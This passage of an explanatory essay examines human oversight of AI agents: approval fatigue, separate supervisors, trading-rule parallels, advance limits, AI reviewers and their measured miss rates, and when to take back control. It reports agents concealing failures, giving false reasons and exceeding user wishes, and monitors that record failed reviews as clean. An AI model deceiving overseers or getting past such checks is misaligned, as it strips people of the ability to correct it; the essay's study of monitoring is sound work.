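Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and her time costs $60 an hour. Reading 1,000 requests carefully then costs $500, and skimming them at three seconds each costs $50. If she catches 90% of dangerous requests by reading carefully and 14% by skimming, the extra $450 raises her chance of preventing the harm by 76 percentage points. Careful reading is therefore worthwhile if the harm would cost more than about $590. A deleted customer database would certainly cost more than that, but an afternoon of lost work might not.

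The 90% catch rate is optimistic, given the experiments. If careful reading catches only 40% of dangerous requests, the harm from each one has to exceed about $1,700 for the reading to be worth its cost. She would also have to stay focused for 100 minutes a day to catch a dangerous request that comes about once a week.

Given these figures, approval fatigue seems partly a reasonable response to a bad job. A developer who skims approval requests saves 90 minutes a day and usually suffers no harm. But when a mistake gets through, the loss may fall on customers or on colleagues who never saw the request.

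### Is a person with an AI better than either alone?

People may miss many of an AI's errors and still improve on what it would have done without them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarise this as worse than "either alone", which overstates the result, because the combination generally did better than people without AI.

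Combining people and AI improved performance when the people were better at the task, and reduced it when the AI was better. This may be because people who know the task better than the AI can tell when to overrule it, while people who know it less well overrule the AI at the wrong moments. Combinations also tended to do better at creating content and to lose performance on decisions, and reviewing an agent's request is a decision.

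These experiments predate most of today's agents, and later studies of people working with agents have been more encouraging. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several in which a person and an agent together outperformed the agent alone, including one by Shao and colleagues with real and simulated users. But outperforming the agent alone is easier than outperforming whichever of the two does better alone. The agents in these studies also made many mistakes that a person could correct. As agents improve, the person will have less to add and may do more harm by overruling them.

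Anthropic's planted commands show how much can depend on the rule for combining a person's decision with an automatic check. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 137 of the 143 that people caught, so people caught only six that it missed. If either the person or the check can block a command, together they stop 943. If the person's approval overrides the check, they stop only 137. This assumes that people would respond the same way after a warning, which is probably too pessimistic, since many would presumably look again at a command the check had just blocked.

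## Should the supervisor be a different person from the user?

Claude Code sends its permission requests to the person who gave it the task, and that person wants the task finished. A company could send the requests to a colleague instead, much as an airline has a second pilot monitor the one who is flying. The colleague would have no reason to hurry the work through, but would also know less about it. Whether this arrangement helps depends on which difference matters more, and on whether the colleague can learn anything the agent didn't tell them.

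### Checking work you want finished

Mitchell and colleagues see a problem when users supervise an agent whose result they want. They propose that supervisors should not benefit from the output they approve, and that employers should drop productivity targets that penalise careful checking.

Baum and Laux accept that a person can oversee a process they also run, but they warn of role conflicts, conflicts of interest and biases. The biases include automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

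Role conflict, conflict of interest and bias need different remedies. The clerk who supervises the refund agent has a role conflict because she must both clear the queue and stop bad refunds, even if she gains nothing from either. She has a conflict of interest if her bonus depends on how many claims she closes. She may also be biased because she wrote the agent's instructions, so it interprets claims much as she does. The retailer can remove the conflict of interest by changing the bonus, without hiring anyone. To remove the role conflict, it has to give one of her duties to someone else. A new supervisor would have no attachment to the clerk's instructions, but could still be biased if he learned about each claim from the agent.

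When the supervisor is also the user, the two roles can conflict so that even an honest person can't fulfil both. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes an HR manager who uses software to choose applicants for interview and must also guard against unfair choices. If she can correct an unfair list only by inviting people who look less suitable, she can't do one duty without neglecting the other.

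The conflict is much weaker when the user would bear the loss. A developer has good reason to check an agent that could delete her own files. The clerk has less reason to check, because she benefits from a shorter queue while the retailer pays for the false claims.

Mitchell and colleagues base their proposal on incentives, not on an experiment that compares users with outsiders. The incentives are real, but a supervisor with no stake in the work can still be inattentive. Anthropic's paid testers had nothing to gain from the dangerous command planted in their session, but 86% of them approved it.

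### Four conditions for an effective supervisor

According to Sterz and colleagues, a supervisor is effective only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does a right to comment if nobody acts on the comments.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help.
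- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests, including those of the system's users.

All four conditions are matters of degree, and how much of each a supervisor needs depends on the job. A supervisor with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, even if they don't care and so aren't effective.

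Separating the supervisor from the user can improve or worsen each condition:

| Condition | How separation may help | How it may harm |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The employer can give the outsider a stop control that the user can't overrule | The outsider may have no authority over the user's team |
| Epistemic access | The outsider hasn't already accepted the user's assumptions | The outsider knows less about the task and its purpose |
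| Self-control | The outsider isn't trying to do another job at the same time | Watching all day is duller than doing the work |
| Fitting intentions | The outsider gains nothing by approving | The outsider loses nothing by blocking good work |

Sterz and colleagues also list factors that usually help or harm each condition. In their list, role conflict harms only fitting intentions, while expertise in the subject helps both epistemic access and causal power. Replacing an expert user with a neutral outsider may therefore fix the supervisor's intentions but weaken their epistemic access and causal power. The change can still be worthwhile, because a supervisor who fails any one condition badly is ineffective, however well they meet the others. But the employer then has to give the outsider the knowledge and authority they lack.

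Whether a supervisor has fitting intentions also depends on incentives and job design. If the retailer blames a risk officer for every bad refund and never for a delayed good one, the officer will have good reason to block too many. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs may even override a system's output to feel needed.

Paperwork can have the opposite effect. Someone who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass because they can't explain their doubts well. The retailer could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of both approvals and rejections, so that neither choice is easier.

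### What an outsider doesn't know

Suppose a sales manager has an agent update the company's prices, and a colleague in finance supervises it. The colleague sees one customer's price fall by 40% and blocks the change, not knowing that the manager had agreed to it to settle a dispute. He then approves an ordinary-looking 3% rise for another customer, whom the manager had promised a fixed price. The manager would have judged both changes correctly and immediately. Better instructions to the agent would help, but people seldom write down everything they know about a customer.

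An outsider who only supervises also loses practice, as Bainbridge's operators did. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) point out that supervisors are typically subject experts, and that supervising can become monotonous and detached from their expertise. In four workshops, they had experts in psychology and computer science check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better when they looked for undeserved points where they knew the AI was weak, or made sure that borderline answers got a fair mark.

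The time limit probably caused some of the frustration. Still, the approaches people preferred require knowledge of both the subject and the AI, so an outsider with neither would have to check everything.

Rotation would help with this. If two sales managers supervised each other's agents, both would know the work and keep practising it, and the company wouldn't need a new post. But the managers might tacitly agree to approve each other's work quickly. A manager who expects a favour in return benefits from approving, so this arrangement only partly satisfies Mitchell and colleagues' condition.

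Authority may be harder to supply than knowledge. A junior risk officer who is formally allowed to stop a sales director's agent may not dare to. A supervisor with no real choice may also feel less involved. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a drone crash than participants who had a choice. These feelings don't measure how well anyone supervised, but a company that wants an outside supervisor to care about the result should probably give that person the power to change it.

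Finally, both people may check less because the other is there. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) tried out a planning template on four cases, including AI in hiring. Writing down who was responsible for what revealed a risk that two official supervisors would each leave the work to the other. This was a paper exercise, so it can't show how often that happens or how much it matters.

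An experiment could compare these losses with the gain in independence. Researchers would plant the same errors in agents' work, have either the user or an informed colleague check it, and count both the errors caught and the good work rejected. They would need about 150 planted errors in each group to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 75% with 80% power.

### The arithmetic of a second check

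A company doesn't have to choose between the user and the colleague, since both can check. How much the extra check is worth depends on whether they miss the same errors. The share of errors that gets past both is

*m* × *k*

where *m* is the share that the user misses and *k* is the share of those errors that the colleague misses too.

Suppose the agent's work contains 100 errors, and the user and a colleague each miss 20. If their mistakes are independent, the colleague misses 20% of what the user missed (*k* = 20%), so they both miss 4 errors. If *k* is 60%, they both miss 12.

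| Who catches the error | Errors, if misses are independent | Errors, if *k* is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 64 | 72 |
| Only the user | 16 | 8 |
| Only the colleague | 16 | 8 |
| Neither | 4 | 12 |

Each person catches 80 errors in both columns, so an employer who tests them separately will find them equally good in either case and may wrongly conclude that only 4% of errors get through. To find out how much their misses overlap, the employer has to show both people the same errors.

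The overlap halves the value of the colleague's work, because he catches 8 of the user's 20 missed errors instead of 16. Suppose the agent makes one error in every 50 changes, and the colleague spends ten minutes checking each change at $60 an hour. Checking 50 changes costs $500. The check is worthwhile if an uncaught error costs more than about $3,100 when the misses are independent, or more than $6,250 when *k* is 60%.

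In the same example, relying on each other becomes dangerous when both people relax. If only the user relaxes, the pair still can't do worse than the colleague alone, who catches 80% of errors. But if both relax until each misses 35% of errors, and *k* is still 60%, 21% get past both, slightly more than the 20% the colleague would miss by working carefully alone.

### When both people read the agent's summary

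Two people will miss some of the same errors because some errors are hard for anyone to see. If both rely on a summary written by the agent, they will also both miss any error it leaves out.

Suppose 10 of the 100 errors don't appear in the summary, so both people miss them. Each person also misses 10 of the 90 that do appear, and these misses are independent. Each still misses 20 errors in total, but the two together miss only the 10 hidden errors plus about one more (90 × 1/9 × 1/9). That makes about 11, close to the 12 in the example with the large overlap. Adding more readers of the same summary would never bring the number below 10.

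If the colleague instead works from the original records, and misses 20% of the errors whether or not the summary mentions them, he misses 2 of the 10 hidden errors and 2 of the 10 visible ones that got past the user. Only 4 get past both, although neither person has become more careful. Adding a second person can double the work of checking, but it may bring only half the benefit if both people rely on the same summary.

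The assumption that summaries leave things out is realistic. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents can give reasons that did not drive their actions and produce reports that conceal failures. An honest summary can also cause overlap. If the refund agent reports "damaged on delivery, refund due", both readers will look at the photo expecting damage, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees software's high estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and then pays more attention to facts that fit it.

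One remedy is for the colleague to judge the case before seeing the agent's answer. This takes longer, and Sterz and colleagues note that people are less willing to accept systems that make them think first. An easier remedy is to give the colleague a different source to check. The user could read the summary and confirm that the refund makes sense, while the colleague compares the photos and the order record with the payment. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend comparing agents' summaries with the raw records of their actions. Software could do some of this comparison, as long as the agent can't edit the records.

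### Independence at a higher level

Sometimes only the user can judge the work in time. Baum and Laux concede that a second supervisor may then be infeasible, and propose layered oversight, in which the user supervises individual actions and someone independent reviews the overall pattern.

Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight. *Real-time oversight* means dealing with single outputs, *systemic oversight* means looking for trends and changing the system or how people use it, and *compliance oversight* means enforcing laws and contracts. One person can have several of these roles. For example, a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system can correct one patient's report and also tell the people responsible for the system about a recurring error.

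At the retailer, the clerk would keep her veto over each refund. An analyst in the finance department would read 50 of the week's 1,000 claims alongside the original photos, and a compliance officer would check that the desk followed consumer law. The clerk would still want a short queue, but she would know that somebody who doesn't share that interest might look at any claim.

How well this works depends on how common the errors are. If the agent wrongly pays 20 of the 1,000 claims, a random sample of 50 has roughly a 64% chance of including at least one. If it wrongly pays two, the chance is about 10%. The analyst can catch more of the expensive mistakes by reading every refund over $500 and sampling only the rest, but she still reads them after the agent has paid them. Layered oversight therefore works well for frequent small errors, but rare errors that nobody can reverse need an independent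 check before the agent acts.

Baum and Laux also suggest showing users who must supervise themselves where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark. A simple program could calculate each refund from the retailer's price list and warn the clerk whenever the agent's figure is more than $20 higher. She would get a second opinion on the amount without a second person, but the program couldn't tell whether the customer broke the goods. Baum and Laux don't claim that either suggestion removes the conflict.

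### Traders and risk staff

European financial regulators require trading algorithms to be supervised both by their users and by people independent of those users. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has applied to firms that trade by algorithm since January 2018. Its *General organisational requirements* separate trading desks from risk control and compliance so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. Under its article on *Real-time monitoring*, each algorithm must be monitored by the trader in charge of it and by either the firm's risk management function or an independent risk control function.

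Under the regulation, an independent monitor must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge him. An outside company may do the monitoring.

Several of its other requirements closely match Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Risk and compliance staff must know enough about the firm's algorithms and strategies, have the skills to follow up automatic alerts, and have enough authority to challenge the traders. Compliance staff must be able to cancel all the firm's open orders themselves or reach someone who can. Alerts must appear within five seconds, so the job depends less on unbroken attention.

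Keeping the trader as a monitor addresses the objection that outsiders know too little. The trader knows what the strategy was meant to do, while the risk officer has less reason to hope that a strange position will turn out well. Knight Capital's staff saw large positions building up but couldn't tell where they came from. The European regulation requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order.

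Two monitors would still be too slow for a failure like Knight's, so the regulation also requires automatic limits that block orders. If the firm wants to send a blocked order anyway, the risk management function has to verify it and a designated person has to authorise it. These exceptional orders therefore need approval from outside the trading desk, but the risk staff don't have to approve thousands of ordinary ones.

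This is probably the best existing model for supervising fast software, though it is expensive. The regulation combines monitoring with limits, testing and staff training, so even a clear fall in trading accidents wouldn't show how much the second monitor contributed.

### Sign-off on AI-written code

Companies split office tasks between different people long before they had AI agents. Under *separation of duties*, the employee who requests a payment can't also approve it, so a thief needs an accomplice. The second person may also catch honest mistakes. Programmers use a similar check in code review, where a colleague reads a change before it goes into use. Knight didn't have a second person check the work of the technician who missed a server.

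The European trading rules require firms to record who made each material change to their software and who approved it. A person designated by senior management must review each such change before it is made. The rules don't expressly forbid the same person from making and approving a change, but the record would show it.

AI agents create a loophole in rules that require every change to have an author and a different reviewer. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a change, the company's software records the agent as the author, and the developer approves the result. The change complies with the rule, even though the only person involved is the developer who wanted it. The company can close the loophole by treating whoever gave the agent the task as the author.

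The best-known test of human sign-off is a rule that Amazon reportedly introduced in March 2026, after a run of outages on its shopping site. More than 22,000 users reported one of the outages. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies requiring this approval (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) or introducing any new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools (Fortune, 2026). It also says that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code (Rogelberg, 2026).

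NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a broader measure: for 90 days, engineers would need to document their changes and get two reviews before releasing them on 335 of Amazon's most important systems. This appears to apply whether or not the engineer used AI. That seems sensible, because a bad change does the same damage either way, and engineers can't avoid the review by not disclosing that they used AI.

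Senior engineers would make good outside supervisors in some respects, since they know the systems and have the authority to refuse changes, but they have limited time for reviews. If six junior engineers each produce five changes a day with an agent's help, and a proper review takes 15 minutes, one senior engineer would need seven and a half hours a day to review them all. Fitting this around other work would mean skimming the changes or making the junior engineers wait.

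None of these accounts includes a measured effect. Comparing outages before and after would overstate the benefit of the new reviews, because a company tends to introduce them after an unusually bad period, and the next few months would probably have been better anyway. Amazon could learn more by randomly assigning changes to either one review or two and comparing how many faults surface later.

It could also estimate *k*, the overlap between its reviewers, from its ordinary records. Suppose the second reviewer found 30 faults in changes the first had passed, and another 45 came to light after release. The first reviewer then missed at least 75 faults, and the second missed 45 of those, or 60%. The true figure would be higher if some faults were never found.

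## Which parts of supervision can be done in advance or by machines?

A senior engineer who needs seven and a half hours a day to review her colleagues' changes can save time in two ways. She can settle some questions in advance by setting limits on what the agents may do, or let software do some of the checking. Either way, she stops looking at most individual actions and has to trust the limits or the software to catch what she would have caught.

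### Setting limits before the agent starts

Advance limits are the permissions, budgets and prohibitions that a supervisor sets before the automation starts. The supervisor of the retailer's refund agent could set them in five steps:

1. **Choose the tools and data.** The agent can read orders and photos and request payments. It can't open the payroll, so a misunderstood claim can't change anyone's salary.
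2. **Cap the spending.** The payment system refuses any refund over $50, and any refund that would take the day's total above $2,000.
3. **List the actions that always need approval,** such as a refund to a different card from the one the customer used.
4. **Make the reversible action the default.** For example, the agent archives old complaints instead of deleting them.
5. **Decide when the agent must stop and ask,** such as when a photo won't open.

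The daily cap is the more important of the two. Without it, an agent that misread its instructions could pay 1,000 false claims of $50 each and lose $50,000. The cap limits the loss between reviews to the daily maximum multiplied by the number of days between them, or $14,000 if the supervisor reviews the payments once a week. But it also applies to valid refunds, so if a faulty product reaches hundreds of customers on the same day, most of them will have to wait.

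A limit also needs something to enforce it. If the $50 rule is only in the agent's instructions, it works only if the AI model follows them, whereas a rule built into the payment system applies whatever the model does.

People often set limits too loosely. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing permission for commands, and many of these permissions were broad enough to allow practically anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly broad rules among a "sizable minority" of internal users at OpenAI. Someone who writes a rule to avoid interruptions has little reason to make it narrow.

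### Patterns that no single action reveals

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that deciding in advance which actions an AI agent may take is a different kind of control from judging its actions one at a time.

Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email and calendar. It declines some meetings each day, always for a sensible reason, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. Students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the declined requests come from them. The research leader considers supervising students one of her main duties and would object to this pattern, even though she could have approved each refusal on its own. She needs a standard for the whole week to see the problem.

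Baum and colleagues call the written form of such standards a *normative agenda*. It has four kinds of content:

- **Purposes:** what the agent should achieve, and which aim comes first when two conflict.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** which actions, tools, data and people are in or out of bounds.
- **Considerations:** the values and duties that should guide the agent where the rules don't settle a case, such as the duty to students.
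- **Escalation triggers:** the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back, such as high stakes or an unfamiliar kind of request.

Spending caps and tool permissions belong to the second kind. A supervisor who sets only those has told the agent what it may do, but not how to choose among the permitted actions.

After the agent has worked for a while, the supervisor reads the record and revises the agenda. She may discover a commitment she had never written down, or a conflict between two considerations that the agenda didn't resolve. Other people may object to something she hadn't considered. She can make some revisions within a single session, but others have to wait until she can see a pattern in a longer record. For this to work, the agenda has to allow for reasons and exceptions, the record has to be short enough for her to read, and her changes have to take effect before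 the next review. Baum and colleagues think that if a high-risk system can't meet these requirements, its owner should postpone using it.

The example shows convincingly that checking single actions isn't enough, but it is less clear that controls must be set before the agent acts. The research leader hadn't written down her duty to students, and she noticed this only after a week of refusals. For that week, the advance limits worked no better than a weekly review would have. They become useful in the second week, when she can tell the agent to ask her before declining more than, say, a third of the students' requests.

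No experiment yet shows that supervisors who write such agendas prevent more harm. Discouragingly, in the earlier simulated day of agent actions, people who first set general rules caught less than people who reviewed every action. But the people who set rules had no chance to revise them over several rounds, which Baum and colleagues consider essential. A fair test would compare the groups again after a few weeks of revision.

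### Interlocks and backup controllers

The simplest machine check is an interlock, a fixed mechanism that makes a dangerous combination of conditions impossible. A microwave oven won't run with its door open, and a railway signal can't show green until the points ahead are locked in position. Fatigue doesn't affect an interlock, and engineers can often test every combination of its inputs because there are so few. But it protects only against the combinations its designers thought of.

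Blocking an action is not always enough, because some processes are dangerous to leave without any control. *Runtime assurance* combines a complex controller that does the job well, but that nobody can prove is always safe, with a simpler, less capable one that engineers have verified keeps the system safe. A monitor lets the complex controller run as long as the simple one could still take over in time.

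Take a warehouse robot that uses complex software to choose its path. Its simple controller can only brake. If the robot moves at speed *v*, brakes at rate *r*, and the monitor checks the distance to the nearest fixed obstacle every *t* seconds, the complex software may continue as long as that distance is greater than

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *r*)

At 2 metres per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared and a check every half second, the robot needs up to 3 metres to stop. Within that distance the monitor applies the brakes, whatever the complex software has planned. The engineers can therefore know that the robot will stop without understanding the plan, but they have to trust the distance sensor and the brakes, since the proof assumes that both work.

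This method suits AI agents only where somebody can define a safe state and a simple way to reach it. For an agent that edits a database, the safe state could be "we can restore every record from last night's copy", and the simple controller would stop the agent and restore the copy. Nobody can write a similar rule for whether an email is tactful. Developers have started to use other AI models for judgements like that.

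### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is a model that decides whether to allow another model's proposed action. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules first let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can reverse. The AI reviewer judges the rest in two passes. Anthropic reports that the quick first pass blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second pass rechecks what the first one blocked and reduces this to 0.4%, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first pass caught.

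The second pass is necessary because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first pass alone would catch nine of them but also block about 850 harmless actions. Both passes together would catch eight and block about 40 harmless actions.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar reviewer. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited access to files and the network, and the reviewer judges only requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from inside the company. The sandbox, a limit set in advance, contained 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

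The developers have published these error rates:

| Developer and test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary actions by its own staff's agents | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Anthropic, real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Anthropic, invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| OpenAI, invented actions beyond the user's wishes | Not stated | Missed 9.7% |
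| OpenAI, invented cases of hostile instructions hidden in the agent's material | Not stated | Missed 0.7% |

The 17% figure is probably the most relevant because it comes from real work, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

An outside test gave a much worse result. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers gave the agent 128 scenarios involving routine maintenance, such as restarting services, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81%. Fixed rules decided over a third of all cases before the AI reviewer could see them, but the reviewer also missed 70% of the dangerous actions it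 did see. The scenarios presumably contained far more doubtful requests than a normal working day, and another Claude model did much of the labelling. Still, the gap between 17% and 81% is too large for a company to rely on either figure for its own work.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The lower rate with auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

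A person who receives only three questions in 10,000 actions can give each one proper attention, but those three are probably among the hardest. She has to judge them without having followed the rest of the work, which is the kind of leftover job Bainbridge warned about. The questions also don't include dangerous actions that the reviewer approved, so she has to check a sample of approvals to find them.

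Software might instead point her to the decisions that most need her attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on records of real programming sessions that ended with the user objecting to something. Each model saw the record up to the objection and had to identify the decision that needed checking and the evidence for it. No model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures, so the models would have missed many decisions that users cared about.

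### When the reviewer resembles the agent

OpenAI and Anthropic both use reviewers from the same model family as the agent, so the reviewer and the agent may misread an instruction in the same way.

The published error rates only partly address this objection. Anthropic's 52 real cases came from its own agents, so the 17% already includes some shared mistakes. But a case entered the collection only if an employee rejected the action or somebody flagged it later, so the 52 exclude any mistake that nobody noticed.

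Developers can also reduce the overlap by choosing what the reviewer sees. Anthropic's reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence it. Adding the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the reviewer worse at catching excessive actions. According to OpenAI's documentation, the Codex reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, but not its hidden reasoning. This gives the reviewer more context, but also more of the agent's own account of events.

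An AI reviewer from a different company than the agent it checks might have different blind spots. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes data from the code-sharing site GitHub which suggest that AI reviewers comment less on work by their own maker's agent than on work by others. They may be overlooking faults, or they may be quibbling less over style. Researchers would have to plant known errors to find out which.

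Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, had one company's model review 20 pieces of work by another's. The reviews raised an important point in eight cases. The experiment didn't include a reviewer from the same company, so it can't show that the difference between companies helped. An AI model from the same family as one of the two being compared judged which points were important.

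The most useful finding is that the software around an automated reviewer can record a failed review as complete. An earlier version of the program could do this when the reviewer had received only 1% of the text, as long as the reviewer replied that all was well. Another fault had the same effect when the reviewing program crashed. A company that automates its checks therefore has to make sure that a failed review stops the work or alerts someone, because it may look just like a clean result in the records.

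### When the machine watches the person

Fitts and his colleagues suggested in 1951 that machines should monitor people. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system is now one of the clearest examples. A pilot in a hard turn can faint, or become disoriented and dive without realising it. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the pilot is about to lose the last chance to pull up, it rolls the wings level, climbs and then returns control.

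The US Air Force began installing the system in its F-16s in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. One was a student who passed out over Arizona in 2016 while his instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him over the radio to recover. We can't know that all of these pilots would have crashed, but an unconscious pilot in a dive has little chance of recovering in time.

The system is a form of runtime assurance, with the pilot in place of the complex controller. It acts as late as it safely can, because pilots would soon switch off a system that interrupted ordinary low flying. Automatic emergency braking in cars works on the same principle. Comparisons of US crash records suggest that this braking and a collision warning together roughly halve the number of crashes into the vehicle ahead.

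Having the machine monitor while the pilot flies avoids most of the problems of human monitors. The machine keeps working equally well through thousands of uneventful hours, and the pilot stays in practice because he still flies. The arrangement works well here because the danger is easy to define and the terrain is already mapped. But it saves no labour, since the pilot still does all the flying. An employer who bought an AI agent to reduce the staff's work would gain little if the staff still did the work while the agent monitored them.

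### The Swedish screening trial

In breast screening, software can take over part of the checking while a person still sees every case. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's X-ray images. In the MASAI trial, software scored the images from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, images with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

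The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to the usual double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reported the two-year follow-up. The numbers of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

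| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers, found later but before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. They called back 83 more women and found 76 more cancers among those called back, so false alarms barely increased.

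Interval cancers are the best test of whether the single reading missed cancers. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they narrowly did. The safe conclusion is that the method misses no more cancers than double reading, or at most slightly more.

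Most of the 76 extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have caused harm. If all of them would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76, but they fell by only 11. Finding a cancer earlier often helps the patient, but the trial hasn't yet shown how many patients benefited.

The trial also tested sorting the images and marking suspicious areas together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes it as the only randomised trial of its kind to have reported results, so nobody has yet confirmed its findings in a country with different radiologists.

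The retailer could copy the sorting rule by having one person check most claims and two check those that software flags as risky. The follow-up would be harder to copy, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually, whereas a customer who received a refund for undamaged goods won't report the mistake. Unless the retailer later found out which claims were valid, for example by fully investigating a random sample, it would know how much checking it had saved but not how many more mistakes it had missed as a result.

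### When to take back control

In the Swedish trial, software set how much human attention each image got. A supervisor of an AI agent has to decide how much attention to give repeatedly during a single task. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when a person should take over from an agent, how carefully to check, and when to hand control back.

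Their main idea is that errors come in clusters. An agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result may then mislead it further. In simplified form, the error rate at any moment in their simulation is

*b* + (1 − *e*) × *m*

where *b* is the basic rate, *m* is the extra rate due to recent errors, and *e* is the effort that goes into checking, from 0 to 1. The extra rate fades as the errors recede into the past.

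Suppose an agent normally makes one error an hour, and each error raises that rate by four, an increase that halves every 15 minutes. Just after two errors in quick succession, the rate is nine an hour. If a person takes over and checks with an effort of one half, the rate drops immediately to five. Even without checking, the rate falls to 1.5 after an hour with no errors, and the person can then reasonably hand the work back.

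The model weighs the quality of the work against the cost of the person's time, the cost of checking, the instability that errors cause and a fee for each handover. Yan and colleagues trained a program to find a good policy in a simulated project. When the agent started in control, the policy put the person in control 46% of the time. That share fell to 0.9% when errors triggered further errors half as strongly, and rose to 74% when they did so one and a half times as strongly. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the person's share from 76% to 14%.

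Switching between person and agent scored better than leaving either in charge throughout. Unlike the model, one policy counted errors without tracking how recent they were, and it did worse. When the person started in control, this policy scored lower than never handing over. Claude Code uses a little of this history in a simple rule that makes it go back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

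These results assume that the supervisor learns of each error promptly, so the noticing time in the timing condition is almost zero. They also assume that checking always weakens the link between one error and the next, and that the person who takes over works as well as someone who had been in charge all along, apart from the handover penalty. The out-of-the-loop problem therefore hardly appears. Yan and colleagues also exclude emergencies, because their policy changes only how likely a handover is in the next moment and can't guarantee an immediate stop.

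Yan and colleagues checked real records to see whether errors cluster. In 78 programming sessions and a separate set of 950 test runs, recent errors helped to predict later ones. But errors would also cluster if some stretches of work were harder than others. They allowed for some differences between tasks, though probably not all. The cause matters because a person who takes over can break a chain of errors but can't make a hard task easy. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having a person correct the agent's first error in a random half of sessions and leave it in the others. If the agent then makes about as many further errors in both halves, the early takeover isn't worthwhile.

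## What does the law require, and who answers when supervision fails?

Most employers can decide how closely a person watches an AI agent and when that person takes over. But lawmakers have defined the supervisor's job for some uses of AI, and for cars and ships that steer themselves. Their rules differ on whether anyone has to watch the whole time, whether the supervisor must be a separate person, and who pays when something goes wrong.

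### What the EU requires of an overseer

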